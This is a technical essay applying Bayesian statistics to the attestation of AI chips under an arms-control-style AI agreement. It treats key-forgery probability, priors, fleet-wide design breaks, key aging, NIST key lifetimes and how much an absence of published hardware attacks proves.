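Suppose that 200 of 1,000 operators are cheating, a prior of 20%. All 800 honest operators return valid attestations. If k is 0.05, 10 of the cheats do too, and the probability that a valid attestation is false is 10/810, or about 1.2%. If k is 0.5, 100 of the cheats return valid attestations, and the probability is 100/900, or about 11%.

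Suppose that an operator in the first group also has an 8% chance of running undeclared chips, independently of what he does with the declared one. The probability that he is breaking at least one rule is then 1 − (0.988 × 0.92), or about 9%, compared with a 5% chance that he is able to forge the attestation and a 1.2% chance that it is false.

Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Attestation meets this weak standard whenever k is below 1. At k = 0.9, a valid attestation would lower a 20% suspicion only to about 18%.

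Honest chips sometimes fail the check too, because of a network fault or late firmware update. If they pass 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass at k = 0.05 falls from 20 to 19.8, so 1/k is an upper limit. A failed check has a likelihood ratio of 95 in favour of cheating, because cheats fail 95% of the time and honest operators 1%. But if only one operator in a thousand cheats, the probability that a failed check comes from a cheat is still only about 9%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the general point that when guilt is much rarer than false alarms, most of the people a screening system flags are innocent.

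### A hundred attestations from one key

An appraiser might try to get past the limit by requesting more attestations. If each valid attestation multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.05, a hundred of them would multiply the odds by 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰, making cheating negligibly likely however suspicious the appraiser was at first.

Turing multiplied likelihood ratios in this way, but only for pieces of evidence that are independent once we know whether the theory is true. Attestations from one key do not meet this condition, because a cheat can answer every challenge if he has the key and none if he doesn't. He therefore passes a hundred checks with probability k, the same as for one check, and the likelihood ratio is still 1/k. Later answers, however fresh, do not help us decide whether he stole the key before the first check.

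Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied how a hidden failure common to all the tests limits repeated evidence. One of their examples is a police line-up. If the staff have arranged it so that the suspect stands out, each new witness will tend to pick him for the same bad reason. With a 1% chance of such a bias and a 50% prior of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt up to 95%. Another example is a test for prime numbers that cryptographic software repeats many times. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so the error after n rounds should be no more than (1/4)ⁿ. But a memory fault could make the program accept everything, and if p is the chance of that fault, the error is

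(1/4)ⁿ × (1 − p) + p,

which never falls below p.

Repeating an attestation helps against a cheat who depends on luck. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a smuggler has sold a chip and has a 3% chance of having copied its key first. Without the key, he has to forward each challenge to the buyer, who answers half the time. The probability that he passes n checks is 0.5ⁿ × 0.97 + 0.03. For one check it is 51.5%, so a valid attestation has a likelihood ratio of only about 2 in favour of honesty. After ten checks the probability is 3.1% and the ratio is 32. More checks can never raise the ratio above about 33, because the 3% chance that he has the key remains.

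A perfect record can count against the operator. Gunn and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of unanimous witnesses, each additional one lowers the probability of guilt, because real witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement begins to suggest bias. Suppose an honest chip passes each daily check 99% of the time and a forger with the key always passes. The honest chip has a 37% chance of passing a hundred checks in a row. With k = 0.05, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is then about 7, down from 19.8 after the first check. The appraiser shouldn't rely on this, though, because a careful forger will deliberately miss an occasional check.

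### A fleet of 10,000 chips

Things get more complicated when an operator has many chips, because a design-wide break would expose all of them at once. The figures here are invented too. Suppose that he has 10,000 chips of one model, and that there is a 2% chance of such a break. If there is none, each chip separately has a 0.1% chance that he has extracted its key. The expected number of chips open to forgery is

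0.02 × 10,000 + 0.98 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 + 9.8,

or about 210.

The actual number will almost certainly be far from 210. There is a 98% chance of no design-wide break, in which case the number is around 10, usually between 4 and 16. There is a 2% chance of such a break, in which case the number is 10,000.

An appraiser should ask how likely it is that the number of chips with false reports exceeds what he can tolerate. Whether he can tolerate 500 or only 100, the probability is 2%, because there is a 2% chance that the operator can misreport all 10,000 chips, and in the other 98% of cases the number is well within either limit. If he looked only at the average of 210, he could overlook the 2% risk when his limit is 500, or reject a fleet that is very likely acceptable when his limit is 100.

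The average can also mislead the appraiser about what 10,000 valid attestations prove. Suppose the operator has secretly moved 1,000 of the chips to a forbidden country, they cannot answer from there, and the appraiser expects a reply in each chip's own name. If the operator had to extract the keys one by one, with a 0.1% chance of success for each, the chance of getting all 1,000 would be 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. But a design-wide break, which has a 2% chance, would give him all of them at once. The likelihood ratio for the whole fleet is therefore about 50. For a single chip, k is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which gives a ratio of 48, so 10,000 valid signatures are barely better evidence than one.

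Even 50 is probably too generous, because the calculation treats each key extraction as independent. An operator who has learned to extract one chip's key can usually repeat the procedure on the next chip.

### The dispute over the prior

All of these results start from a prior probability of cheating, and critics can fairly object that this prior is a political guess. No statistics exist on how often governments would cheat on an AI agreement, and an official who assigns one country a 20% probability and another 1% is making an accusation.

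The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has faced this objection. Its state-level concept lets it consider what it knows about a country as a whole when it plans inspections and draws conclusions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Russia asked the agency for a list of the "state-specific factors" it would use, and Russia and a few others worried that the results would be subjective. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported further questions, especially from Russia, about whether information from third parties would bias the system. The Russian Mission to the UN has called the approach "merely an experiment" pending a decision by the agency's board, and has appealed to the presumption of innocence. A 50% prior seems hard to reconcile with that presumption.

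One reply is that the appraiser doesn't need to state a prior, and can instead report k and the likelihood ratio and let each reader supply a prior. Forensic scientists work this way. Weir (2007) explains in *The rarity of DNA profiles* that the scientist estimates the likelihood ratio of a DNA match, while the people making the decision want the posterior odds.

Suppose two governments read the same report on a third country's chips. One trusts the country and starts with a 1% prior probability that it is cheating; the other is its rival and starts at 50%. Both would demand an inspection if the probability of cheating were above 2%. The table is also illustrative and includes the earlier 20% prior for comparison.

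| Prior probability of cheating | After a valid attestation, k = 0.05 | After a valid attestation, k = 0.5 | Largest k that brings the probability down to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | Already below 2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 11% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% | 0.02 |

The trusting government would not have demanded an inspection even without the attestation, so the attestation doesn't change what it does. The rival demands one even at k = 0.05, and would be satisfied only if k were about 0.02 or less. The two governments can agree completely on the evidence and still disagree about the inspection. The reply does keep the accusation out of the appraiser's report, and it lets the governments see where they disagree. But an inspectorate that must itself decide whether to send inspectors can't leave the prior to its readers.

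Priors matter this much because the evidence is weak. In another example, Turing guessed that the chance of a certain rule in a cipher was 1 in 5,000,000, and described part of his reasoning as "a complete guess". Three messages that fitted the rule then multiplied the odds by about 300 million, to 60 to 1 in its favour. If the true prior had been ten times smaller, the odds would still have been 6 to 1 in its favour. A likelihood ratio of 20 is too small to make up for a bad guess in the same way.

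The prior and k are also not independent, so a reader can't simply combine his own prior with somebody else's k. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models secret cheating on an AI agreement as a gamble on not being caught. In its worked example, cheating and cooperating are equally attractive when the chance of detection is about 32%. If attestation were the only check, the chance of detection would be 1 − k, and with the same payoffs cheating would become worthwhile once k rose above about 0.68. A government that believes k is high should therefore raise its prior too.

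Operators who know they can forge are also more likely to cheat. Suppose that 10 operators in 100 can forge and that 5 of them cheat, while 9 of the other 90 cheat and hope that nobody checks. Five of the 14 cheats can forge, so k is 5/14, or 36%. An appraiser who instead set k to 10%, the share of all operators who can forge, would put the probability that a valid attestation is false at 1.6%. The correct figure is 5/91, or 5.5%.

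*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) describes a way to calculate probabilities without agreeing on a single prior. Beaumont and Huth developed it with arms control in mind, where there are few or no data on how well inspections work. The analyst enters ranges for the uncertain numbers, along with any rules that connect them (for example, that the prior rises with k), and software finds the lowest and highest results consistent with these inputs. For priors from 1% to 50% and k from 0.05 to 0.5, the probability of cheating after a valid attestation ranges from 0.05% to 33%, which is too wide to be much help. But if the two governments could agree that k was at most 0.02, the top of the range would fall to just under 2%, and both could accept the attestation without agreeing on a prior.

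## How the chance of a stolen key grows with time

A single value of k cannot hold for a chip's whole life, because an operator who could not copy a key when he bought the chip may have since learned how or found someone who sells the method. It is therefore natural to trust a key less as it ages, but "key age" can mean four different lengths of time.

### Four clocks

The design clock starts when a chip model goes on sale and anyone with the money can buy one to study. It is the same for every chip of that model, and it is relevant to whether anyone yet knows how to extract a key. If a new chip reuses an older chip's startup code, the clock effectively starts earlier, because attackers could begin studying that code when the older chip came out.

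The key clock starts when the key is created. An H100 has two key clocks, one for its identity key and one for its attestation key, which restarts when a firmware update changes that key. On AMD's processors the restart can lag because, according to Asad and colleagues, a machine can run new firmware and still sign with the old version's key until AMD makes the new certificates available. A key's age matters little by itself, since the key in a chip that nobody has unpacked is about as secret after three years as on the first day.

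The custody clock counts the time a chip has spent with anyone who could work on it unobserved, including earlier owners. After the TEE.fail attack, Elod, a user of Intel's support forum, pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* that a thief could take a processor's key months or years before the processor is installed, for example if it is second-hand, and use the key later. Sealing the server stops the clock but doesn't remove the time already counted.

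The renewal clock measures the time since the appraiser last lowered k because of evidence that did not depend on the old key, such as the supervised loading of a new key.

Suppose two chips of the same model left the factory on the same day. Both went to a data centre where cameras and inspectors watch the servers continuously, but one of them spent a month in an unknown warehouse a year ago.

| Clock | Chip that never left | Chip that spent a month away |
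|---|---|---|
| Design on sale | 3 years | 3 years |
| Key in existence | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Unsupervised custody | None | 1 month |
| Since last renewal | 18 months | 18 months |

A rule based only on the key's age, or only on the last renewal, would treat the chips alike. The renewal came before the month in the warehouse, so it gives no evidence of what happened there.

### From a yearly rate to k

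To put numbers on the difference, the appraiser needs a hazard rate, written λ (lambda): the chance per unit of time that a break happens, given that none has happened yet. Let S(t) be the probability that there has been no break by time t. Over a short interval Δt, the chance of a break is λΔt, so

S(t + Δt) = S(t) × (1 − λΔt).

If λ is constant, shrinking the interval towards zero gives S(t) = exp(−λt). The operator can forge once the break has happened, so

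k(t) = 1 − exp(−λt).

This formula assumes that k starts at zero and that the operator has unwatched access throughout. With an invented λ of 5% a year, k is 4.9% after one year, 18.1% after four and 39% after ten. The four-year figure is less than four times 5% because a chip can have its first break in a later year only if it survived the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio of a valid attestation is about 20 after one year and 5.5 after four. If an appraiser initially puts the probability of cheating at 20%, a valid attestation would lower it to 1.2% at the end of the first year, or to 4.3% at the end of the fourth.

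If there is a chance k₀ that someone copied the key in the factory before delivery, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − k₀) × exp(−λt). With k₀ at 2%, k is 19.8% after four years.

For the chip's month in the warehouse, the appraiser should allow up to a 9.5% chance that the key was stolen, depending on how likely it is that the warehouse was working with the present operator. The design had been on sale for two years when the chip arrived, so at 5% a year, there was a 9.5% chance that a determined holder already knew a method. A month would have been ample time to use it, since TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. The 9.5% is about 23 times the 0.4% that one month at 5% a year would add. That smaller figure is far too low because the 5% mostly reflects the chance that someone finds a method, and they can look for one on other chips.

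Six months in the warehouse would have been only a little worse than one month. A month there a year earlier would have been about half as dangerous, because fewer people would have had time to find a method. If someone invents a laboratory attack next year, it won't affect either chip as long as both stay under the cameras. A software attack could affect both, since an operator can run it without opening the server.

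### Does the rate fall or rise?

λ may vary from year to year, in which case the sum of the yearly rates replaces λt in the formula. The illustration below shows three patterns of yearly rates that have the same total after four years.

| Yearly rates, years 1 to 5 | k after 1 year | After 2 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling: 8, 6, 4, 2, 1% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Constant: 5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
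| Rising: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 18.1% | 25.9% |

An appraiser who wrongly assumed a constant rate of key theft would trust new chips too much if the true rate was falling, and old chips too much if it was rising.

The best evidence for a falling rate comes from software. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tracked security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, for seven and a half years, concentrating on flaws already in the May 1998 version. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. People had found and fixed flaws, so fewer remained. In the best-fitting model, the expected rate fell from about 19 reports a year to about 9.

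The rate of discovery fell slowly, though. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, and nine a year is still a lot when a forger may need only one. Rescorla had earlier concluded, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Ozment and Schechter replied that his database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. Shi, Zou and colleagues later supported them in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code, which suggests that the improvement came from repairing old code.

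The OpenBSD result is hard to apply to chips because nobody can repair silicon already in use. Firmware is closer to the OpenBSD case because it can be updated, though an owner can decline the update, as with AMD's Milan processors.

Falling prices also push the rate up, as they did for memory-bus equipment, because more people can then attempt an attack.

A third reason to expect a rising rate is that attackers need time to learn a system. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*. In 62% of releases, the gap between release and the first flaw, which they call the honeymoon, was longer than the gap between the first flaw and the second. If the easiest flaws came to light first, the first gap should be shorter. The median ratio of the first gap to the second was 1.54, and for major releases it was 1.8.

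Of the first flaws found, 77% had also been present in an earlier version, so they were not especially easy ones that everyone had overlooked. Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new release. They also report that Windows XP had 28 reported flaws in its first year and 119 in a later year, after six years on sale.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Discovery may speed up while attackers learn a system and slow down once repairs have removed most of the flaws. OpenBSD's developers had already audited their code extensively before the study began, so Ozment and Schechter may have seen only the slowdown. The median honeymoon in the software study was 110 days, but for an AI chip it could plausibly last years, because the hardware is expensive and the vendor publishes little about its internals. Silicon flaws cannot be repaired to bring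 the rate down afterwards, so a rising rate seems the safer assumption for laboratory attacks. For firmware, a rate that rises and later declines is more plausible if appraisers reject reports from old versions.

### What the public cases suggest

We can roughly estimate λ from the dated attacks on Intel and AMD processors. There were ten well-known attacks from August 2018 to the end of 2026, or about 1.2 a year. Five worked on Intel products and six on AMD products, with one attack counted for both, which gives rates of roughly 0.6 and 0.7 a year. At 0.6 a year, the chance of at least one new public break in any given year is 45%.

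Ten cases are too few to show the shape of the curve. Four fell in the first half of the period and six in the second, which could easily be chance. The cases were also clustered, with five appearing between September 2025 and May 2026. Three of those five were attacks that tapped the memory bus in related ways. Clark and colleagues suggest that one discovery can make the next easier because the second flaw resembles the first, because the tools already exist, or because the news attracts other attackers. If so, λ should jump after a public break in a similar product, but the constant-rate formula keeps λ fixed.

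The 45% figure is a poor guide to AI chips. It is probably too high because the list includes only successful attacks on two heavily studied product families and omits the years in which other designs went unbroken. It also counts published methods, which an operator must still apply to their own chips. But it could be too low for a state that funds its own research and publishes nothing. Physical differences also matter, since half of the ten attacks required physical access to the machine, and the equipment used in the 2025 attacks would not reach an H100's memory. The sizes of these corrections are unknown, so the 5% in the illustrations is a guess, not an estimate from this record.

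### NIST's limits on a key's working life

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends limits on a key's cryptoperiod, the time during which it may remain in use. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) suggests a maximum of about one to three years for a private key that makes signatures, and the 2025 draft revision gives the same range.

According to the draft, the choice between one year and two depends mainly on the concern that someone is more likely to gain unauthorised access to the key within two years than within one. k(t) rests on the same reasoning. NIST gives six reasons for a limit, and some apply more than others to a secret burned into a chip's fuses at the factory.

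| What a shorter period limits | Relevance to a fused key |
|---|---|
| Material for a mathematical attack | Slight, though an owner can make his chip sign repeatedly and measure its electrical leakage |
| Damage from one stolen key | High, because the thief can otherwise use it for the life of the chip |
| Use of one algorithm | Slight, unless the chip outlives the algorithm |
| Time to defeat physical, procedural and logical protections | Highest, because the owner can work on the chip for years |
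| Harm from accidental disclosure | Some, if the vendor kept a copy of the secret |
| Time for heavy computation | Slight with modern signatures |

The design of a fused key makes it hardest to act on the most important reasons for limiting how long the key is used. NIST says that the owner must destroy a private signature key at the end of its period of use, but a firmware update replaces only the derived attestation key and leaves the fused secret in place. For a master key, from which a system derives other keys, NIST suggests that a period of about one year might be appropriate.

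A chipmaker could cite two of NIST's own exceptions to justify changing keys less often. Careless changes can expose keys, so with strong cryptography in hardware it may be wiser to make fewer, well-controlled changes. And where replacing a very large number of keys would be very expensive, it may be better to spend the money on stronger protection and keep the keys longer. Both exceptions are reasonable for a company guarding its own keys. But NIST's range of one to three years assumes that keys with more sensitive uses are kept in more secure places. The opposite may be true in a suspect's building, because the suspect gains more from stealing a key when an appraiser relies on it more. Even three years is therefore not obviously cautious for an export regulator.

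### AI and the search for flaws

Neither software study measures the effort spent looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter say that the discovery rate depends on how many people are looking, how long they spend and how skilled they are, and that vulnerability reports record none of this. AI systems that search code for flaws change these quantities. Any discovery rate an appraiser takes from past data reflects how much searching people could do at the time.

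The effect should be largest for attacks that need only software. A program can examine firmware around the clock and try out candidate attacks on a machine the operator owns. It needs firmware it can read, and vendors often encrypt theirs, but the encryption can be defeated. In the Milan case, according to Asad and colleagues, researchers combined a flaw in how the processor's boot code decrypted firmware with missing write protection on the processor's fuses. Although the weakness was partly in the hardware, exploiting it didn't require a laboratory.

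AI will probably speed up laboratory attacks less. It may help to design a circuit or interpret measurements, but someone must still obtain the chip, open its package without destroying it and wait for the instruments.

Suppose the 5% annual rate consists of 3% for software attacks and 2% for laboratory attacks, and that AI quadruples the software rate. All these numbers are invented. A chip under constant watch faces only the software attacks.

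| k after two years | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip in unwatched custody | 9.5% | 24.4% |
| Chip under constant watch | 5.8% | 21.3% |

Watching the chip removes more than a third of the risk before the change but about an eighth afterwards, because cameras can't detect a software attack. An inspectorate that relies on physical supervision would then have to control the software on the host computer too.

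Vendors can use the same tools, with the advantage that they can search the source code before release. This should make future chips safer and speed up firmware fixes, but it does much less for chips already in the field. AI may therefore lower λ for next year's design while raising it for the chips an export regulator is already tracking.

### Old records after a break

Attestations made before a key was stolen can still be trusted if a third-party timestamping service signed a fingerprint of each report together with the date. An operator who steals the key in year four can forge a report dated year one, but he cannot get a year-one timestamp for it. NIST accepts this reasoning for signatures in general, and allows a public key to verify an old signature if the signature's timestamp falls within the period when the private key was in use. The appraiser is then relying on the timestamping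 service as well as the key.

With λ at 5%, k stays at 4.9% for a report that the service timestamped at the end of year one. A new report at the end of year four has a k of 18.1%, and so does an old one without a timestamp, because the operator could have written it at any time up to then. The appraiser's own log of nonces and replies may be enough to convince him of a report's date, but a government that distrusts him will want the date from someone else. If investigators later learn that the operator had the method in the first year, k rises for the timestamped report too, because the key may have been stolen before the report was timestamped.

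Even a genuine record describes only the day it was signed. Asad and colleagues point out that a report cannot reflect a later attack. It cannot reflect a later sale either. If operators secretly move 3% of chips a year, a chip that was certainly in place at the end of year one has an 8.6% chance of having left by the end of year four. An inspectorate can use the old record to establish which chips an operator had at the start and to narrow down when one disappeared, but it needs newer evidence to know where the chip is today.

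## What the absence of public breaks is worth

None of the well-known attacks since 2018 extracted an attestation key from an AI chip. A chipmaker might cite that record as a reason to keep k low. How much weight an appraiser should give it depends on who was looking for a way to extract a key and what they would have done if they had found one.

### The argument from silence

Spelled out, the argument runs:

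1. Able people have tried to extract a key from this chip model.
2. If extraction were feasible, they would have succeeded by now.
3. If they had succeeded, they would have published.
4. Nobody has published, so extraction is probably not feasible.

An appraiser can put a probability on each premise. Let a be the probability that able people have tried, b the probability that they would have succeeded against a breakable design, and c the probability that they would have published a success. If the design is breakable, a public break will have appeared with probability abc, so the probability of silence is 1 − abc. If the design is sound, silence is certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of a sound design is therefore

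1/(1 − abc).

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.7 and c is 0.8. Their product is 0.34 and the ratio is only 1.5, so an appraiser who began at even odds would still think it 40% likely that the design is breakable. If each premise were 90% probable, the ratio would be 3.7 and the chance of a breakable design would be 21%. A valid attestation at k = 0.05 has a ratio of 20. For the absence of public breaks to be equally strong evidence, each premise would have to be about 98% probable.

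The absence of public breaks is also evidence against the premises. In the first example, it lowers the probability that able people have tried from 60% to 52%, because one explanation for the absence is that nobody looked.

### How much study AI chips have had

NVIDIA's confidential computing on graphics chips had received little public scrutiny by mid-2025. Gu and colleagues described their account that year as the first in-depth examination of it, more than three years after NVIDIA announced the H100. Other researchers had begun to work on the protected mode, but mostly to make it faster. Only the driver's kernel module was open source. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the chip's internal processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents name one and a conference presentation suggests another. They ran their experiments largely through the driver, so their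 results are little evidence about whether someone with a laboratory could read the chip's fuses.

Price is another obstacle, since an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, a team that ruined 20 while learning to open the package would spend $600,000 on chips alone. The TEE.fail researchers, by contrast, needed less than $1,000 of equipment. Renting an H100 by the hour is cheap, but a tenant can't take the server apart. A state that already owns thousands of chips faces neither problem.

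Researchers do have an incentive to attack the hardware, because the first team to extract a key from an NVIDIA chip would get a great deal of attention. Researchers published the memory-bus attacks of 2025 even though the vendors regarded them as out of scope. Used chips will also become cheaper. For now, though, a fair number of people have probably looked for software flaws, while very few have tried a laboratory attack.

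### Flaws that evaluators missed

Smart cards and similar security chips have had far more scrutiny. Their makers pay evaluators to attack them and give the evaluators confidential documents. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips, including those in YubiKeys (small devices for logging in to accounts). The time taken by one step in the chip's signature calculation depended on a secret number. Someone holding the device could measure its electromagnetic emissions while it signed and work out the private key. According to NinjaLab, the weakness went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

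In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published ROCA, another vulnerability in Infineon's products. The software library that generated keys on the chips chose its prime numbers from too small a set, so for common key lengths an attacker could compute the private key from the public key at a feasible cost, without touching the chip. Infineon had supplied the library in certified products since 2012 or earlier. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

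In both cases, skilled people with better access than any outsider has to an H100 looked for flaws and missed one that was there. But both cases are famous because someone eventually found the flaw, and nobody has counted the designs that received the same scrutiny and had no flaw. The cases are therefore good evidence that b can be well below 1 after a decade, but they provide little evidence of its usual value.

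### Discoveries that stay private

Researchers who intend to publish usually wait for the vendor to prepare a fix. Downfall, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary software steal data and keys from other programs, became public on 8 August 2023 after an embargo of nearly 12 months. For ROCA the delay was about eight months. A count of published breaks is therefore some months out of date, and for hardware flaws it is prudent to treat the absence of published breaks in the most recent year as no evidence either way. Enforcement of a fix can also lag behind publication. Intel released new verification data for Downfall on the day of the announcement, but scheduled its own attestation service to enforce the update later in the year. An appraiser who relied on that service would have kept accepting vulnerable machines until then.

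Other discoverers never intend to publish. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes a market in zero-day exploits, methods of attack that use flaws unknown to the vendor. Some vendors pay for reports of such flaws, but most of the trade is between buyers and sellers who prefer secrecy. Reported prices at the time exceeded $100,000, and the US government was the largest buyer.

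The best available evidence on how long secret flaws stay secret comes from one such seller, an anonymous company that RAND calls Busby. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presents RAND's analysis of 207 flaws that Busby collected between 2002 and 2016, along with the exploits it built for them. Earlier studies relied on manufactured data or on flaws that people had reported to vendors, according to The Intercept (2017).

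RAND used life insurers' methods to estimate how long a flaw lasts before it becomes public. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the flaws the company held, and over the whole 14 years they found and published 40%. Building a working exploit took a month or less in over 70% of cases, so the holder of a flaw can have one ready long before anyone else is likely to find the flaw.

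With an average life of 6.9 years and a constant death rate, a secret flaw has a 56% chance of surviving four years. With a death rate of 5.7% a year, the chance is 79%. By these figures, four years without a public break is only weak evidence that an adversary did not already have such a flaw when the chip went on sale, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3 to 1.8.

RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, which is the right measure for an appraiser interpreting an absence of public breaks. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival agency finds the same flaw in secret, which is a fair complaint in a debate about whether governments should disclose flaws. The sample is a bigger worry, because it came from one company and covered software, and Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections.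 RAND found no reliable link between a flaw's lifespan and the kind of product it was in, but the data were too few to rule one out. Software developers remove flaws by accident when they rewrite code, which cannot happen to silicon after manufacture, so a flaw in a chip might last longer.

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found shorter lives in a sample of 233 flaws, nearly all in widely used software. The longest averages were for business and home IT infrastructure, at 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years. But the researchers included only flaws with a patch date, which left out every flaw that was still secret. They also counted each flaw's life from the last major release before its discovery, although the flaw may be older. Both choices shorten the average, so Busby's stock is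 the better guide to what a secretive holder has.

### What four years without a break can prove

Even if all three premises held and every break became public, the record would be short. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of a failure on the next trial, after n trials without one, as 1/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, a design that has gone four years unbroken has a 17% chance of a break in the fifth. If each day is a trial, the same period is 1,460 trials, and the rule gives a 20% chance of a break in the coming year.

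The two answers look close, but they start from very different assumptions. The rule treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. This implies a 50% chance of a break in the first year if each trial is a year, and a 99.7% chance if each trial is a day. Few people would accept either figure for a new chip.

The rule of three bounds the rate of breaks without needing a prior. If breaks arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t years is exp(−λt), which equals 5% when λ is about 3/t. Four years without a break therefore give an upper bound of about 0.75 breaks a year at 95% confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability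 of being below the bound.

A rate of 0.75 a year would give a 53% chance of a break in the coming year, so the bound excludes very little. If embargoes explain why no breaks were published in the last year, only three years of evidence remain and the bound rises to 1.0 a year. The design would have to go unbroken for 60 years to bring the bound down to 5% a year, the guess used in the earlier illustrations.

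*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same difficulty with aircraft and railway software, where some requirements allow one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argued that better statistics cannot solve it, because the record of failures contains too little information unless people observe the system for a very long time. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

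Years without a break should be counted per chip design, because once someone finds a break, it works on every chip of that model. A million chips of one model that have each run for four years count as one design that has survived four years. Treating them as four million chip-years would, by the rule of three, put the rate below one in a million per chip-year, but that calculation is right only for faults that strike each chip separately, such as a worn-out solder joint. Running a million chips in data centres where nobody is trying to extract a key doesn't test whether extraction is possible.

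Software testers can justify high confidence from a long run of tests without failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 test demands without failure, which supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. They note that this assumes the tests represent real use and whoever checks the results reports every failure. Neither assumption holds for a chip's public record, because researchers do not attack as an owner with a laboratory would, and secret breaks are missing from the record.

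An appraiser might instead pool several designs. Three generations of NVIDIA chips have a longer combined record than one, but they probably share parts and therefore flaws. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods for giving a changed system some credit for its predecessor's safe operation, which assume that the change was an improvement. If the appraiser also pools across manufacturers to get more years, he must count the ten attacks on Intel and AMD, so the record is no longer free of public breaks.

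### Reasoning from partial beliefs

With no failures in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Bishop and colleagues note that experts struggle to state a complete distribution of belief but can sometimes give one point on it, such as 90% confidence that a rate is below some value. Conservative Bayesian inference then assumes the most pessimistic distribution that fits what the expert said.

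If an expert is 90% confident that the yearly chance of a public break is at most 1%, the worst case is that the chance is exactly 1% if he is right and 100% if he is wrong, which averages to 10.9%. Four years without a public break rule out the 100%. The worst case if he is wrong is then a yearly chance of about 21%, which is high enough to matter and low enough that the design had a 38% chance of surviving so far. The worst-case average for the fifth year falls to 1.9%. If the expert had been only 50% confident at the start, it would fall from 50.5% to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a few years without a public break can reassure someone who already had good engineering reasons to trust the design, while leaving others with considerable doubt.

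The calculation treats the years as independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption for software in nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They found that unless an assessor starts with enough confidence in the software, a long run of good results will eventually lower that confidence. In some scenarios, a clean record was less reassuring than one with a few failures. Something similar is plausible for chips, because occasional reports of small flaws in NVIDIA's attestation would at least show that researchers were looking.

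### Searching in public and in secret

The statistics above concern public breaks, whereas k depends on secret ones. A simple model, which is again an illustration, connects the two.

Let θ be the rate at which one unit of search effort finds a working break in a design. Public researchers apply ρ units of effort per year and the adversary applies α, so public breaks arrive at the rate ρθ and secret ones at the rate αθ. The appraiser doesn't know θ, so he describes his belief about it with a Gamma distribution, which is used for quantities that can't be negative. It has a shape s, a second parameter β, and an average of s/β. After t years without a public break, Bayes' rule updates the belief from Gamma(s, β) to Gamma(s, β + ρt), which makes high values of θ less likely.

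If θ were known, the chance of no secret break in t years would be exp(−αθt). Averaging this over the updated belief gives

chance of no secret break = ((β + ρt)/(β + ρt + αt))^s.

With s = 1, β = 10 and ρ = 1, the expected rate of finding breaks is 0.1 a year per unit of effort. The table gives the chance that the adversary has a secret break, first for someone who ignores the public record and then for someone who takes the absence of public breaks into account.

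| Years of silence | α = 1, record ignored | α = 1, silence counted | α = 3, record ignored | α = 3, silence counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 75% | 60% |
| 20 | 67% | 40% | 86% | 67% |
| Without end | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% |

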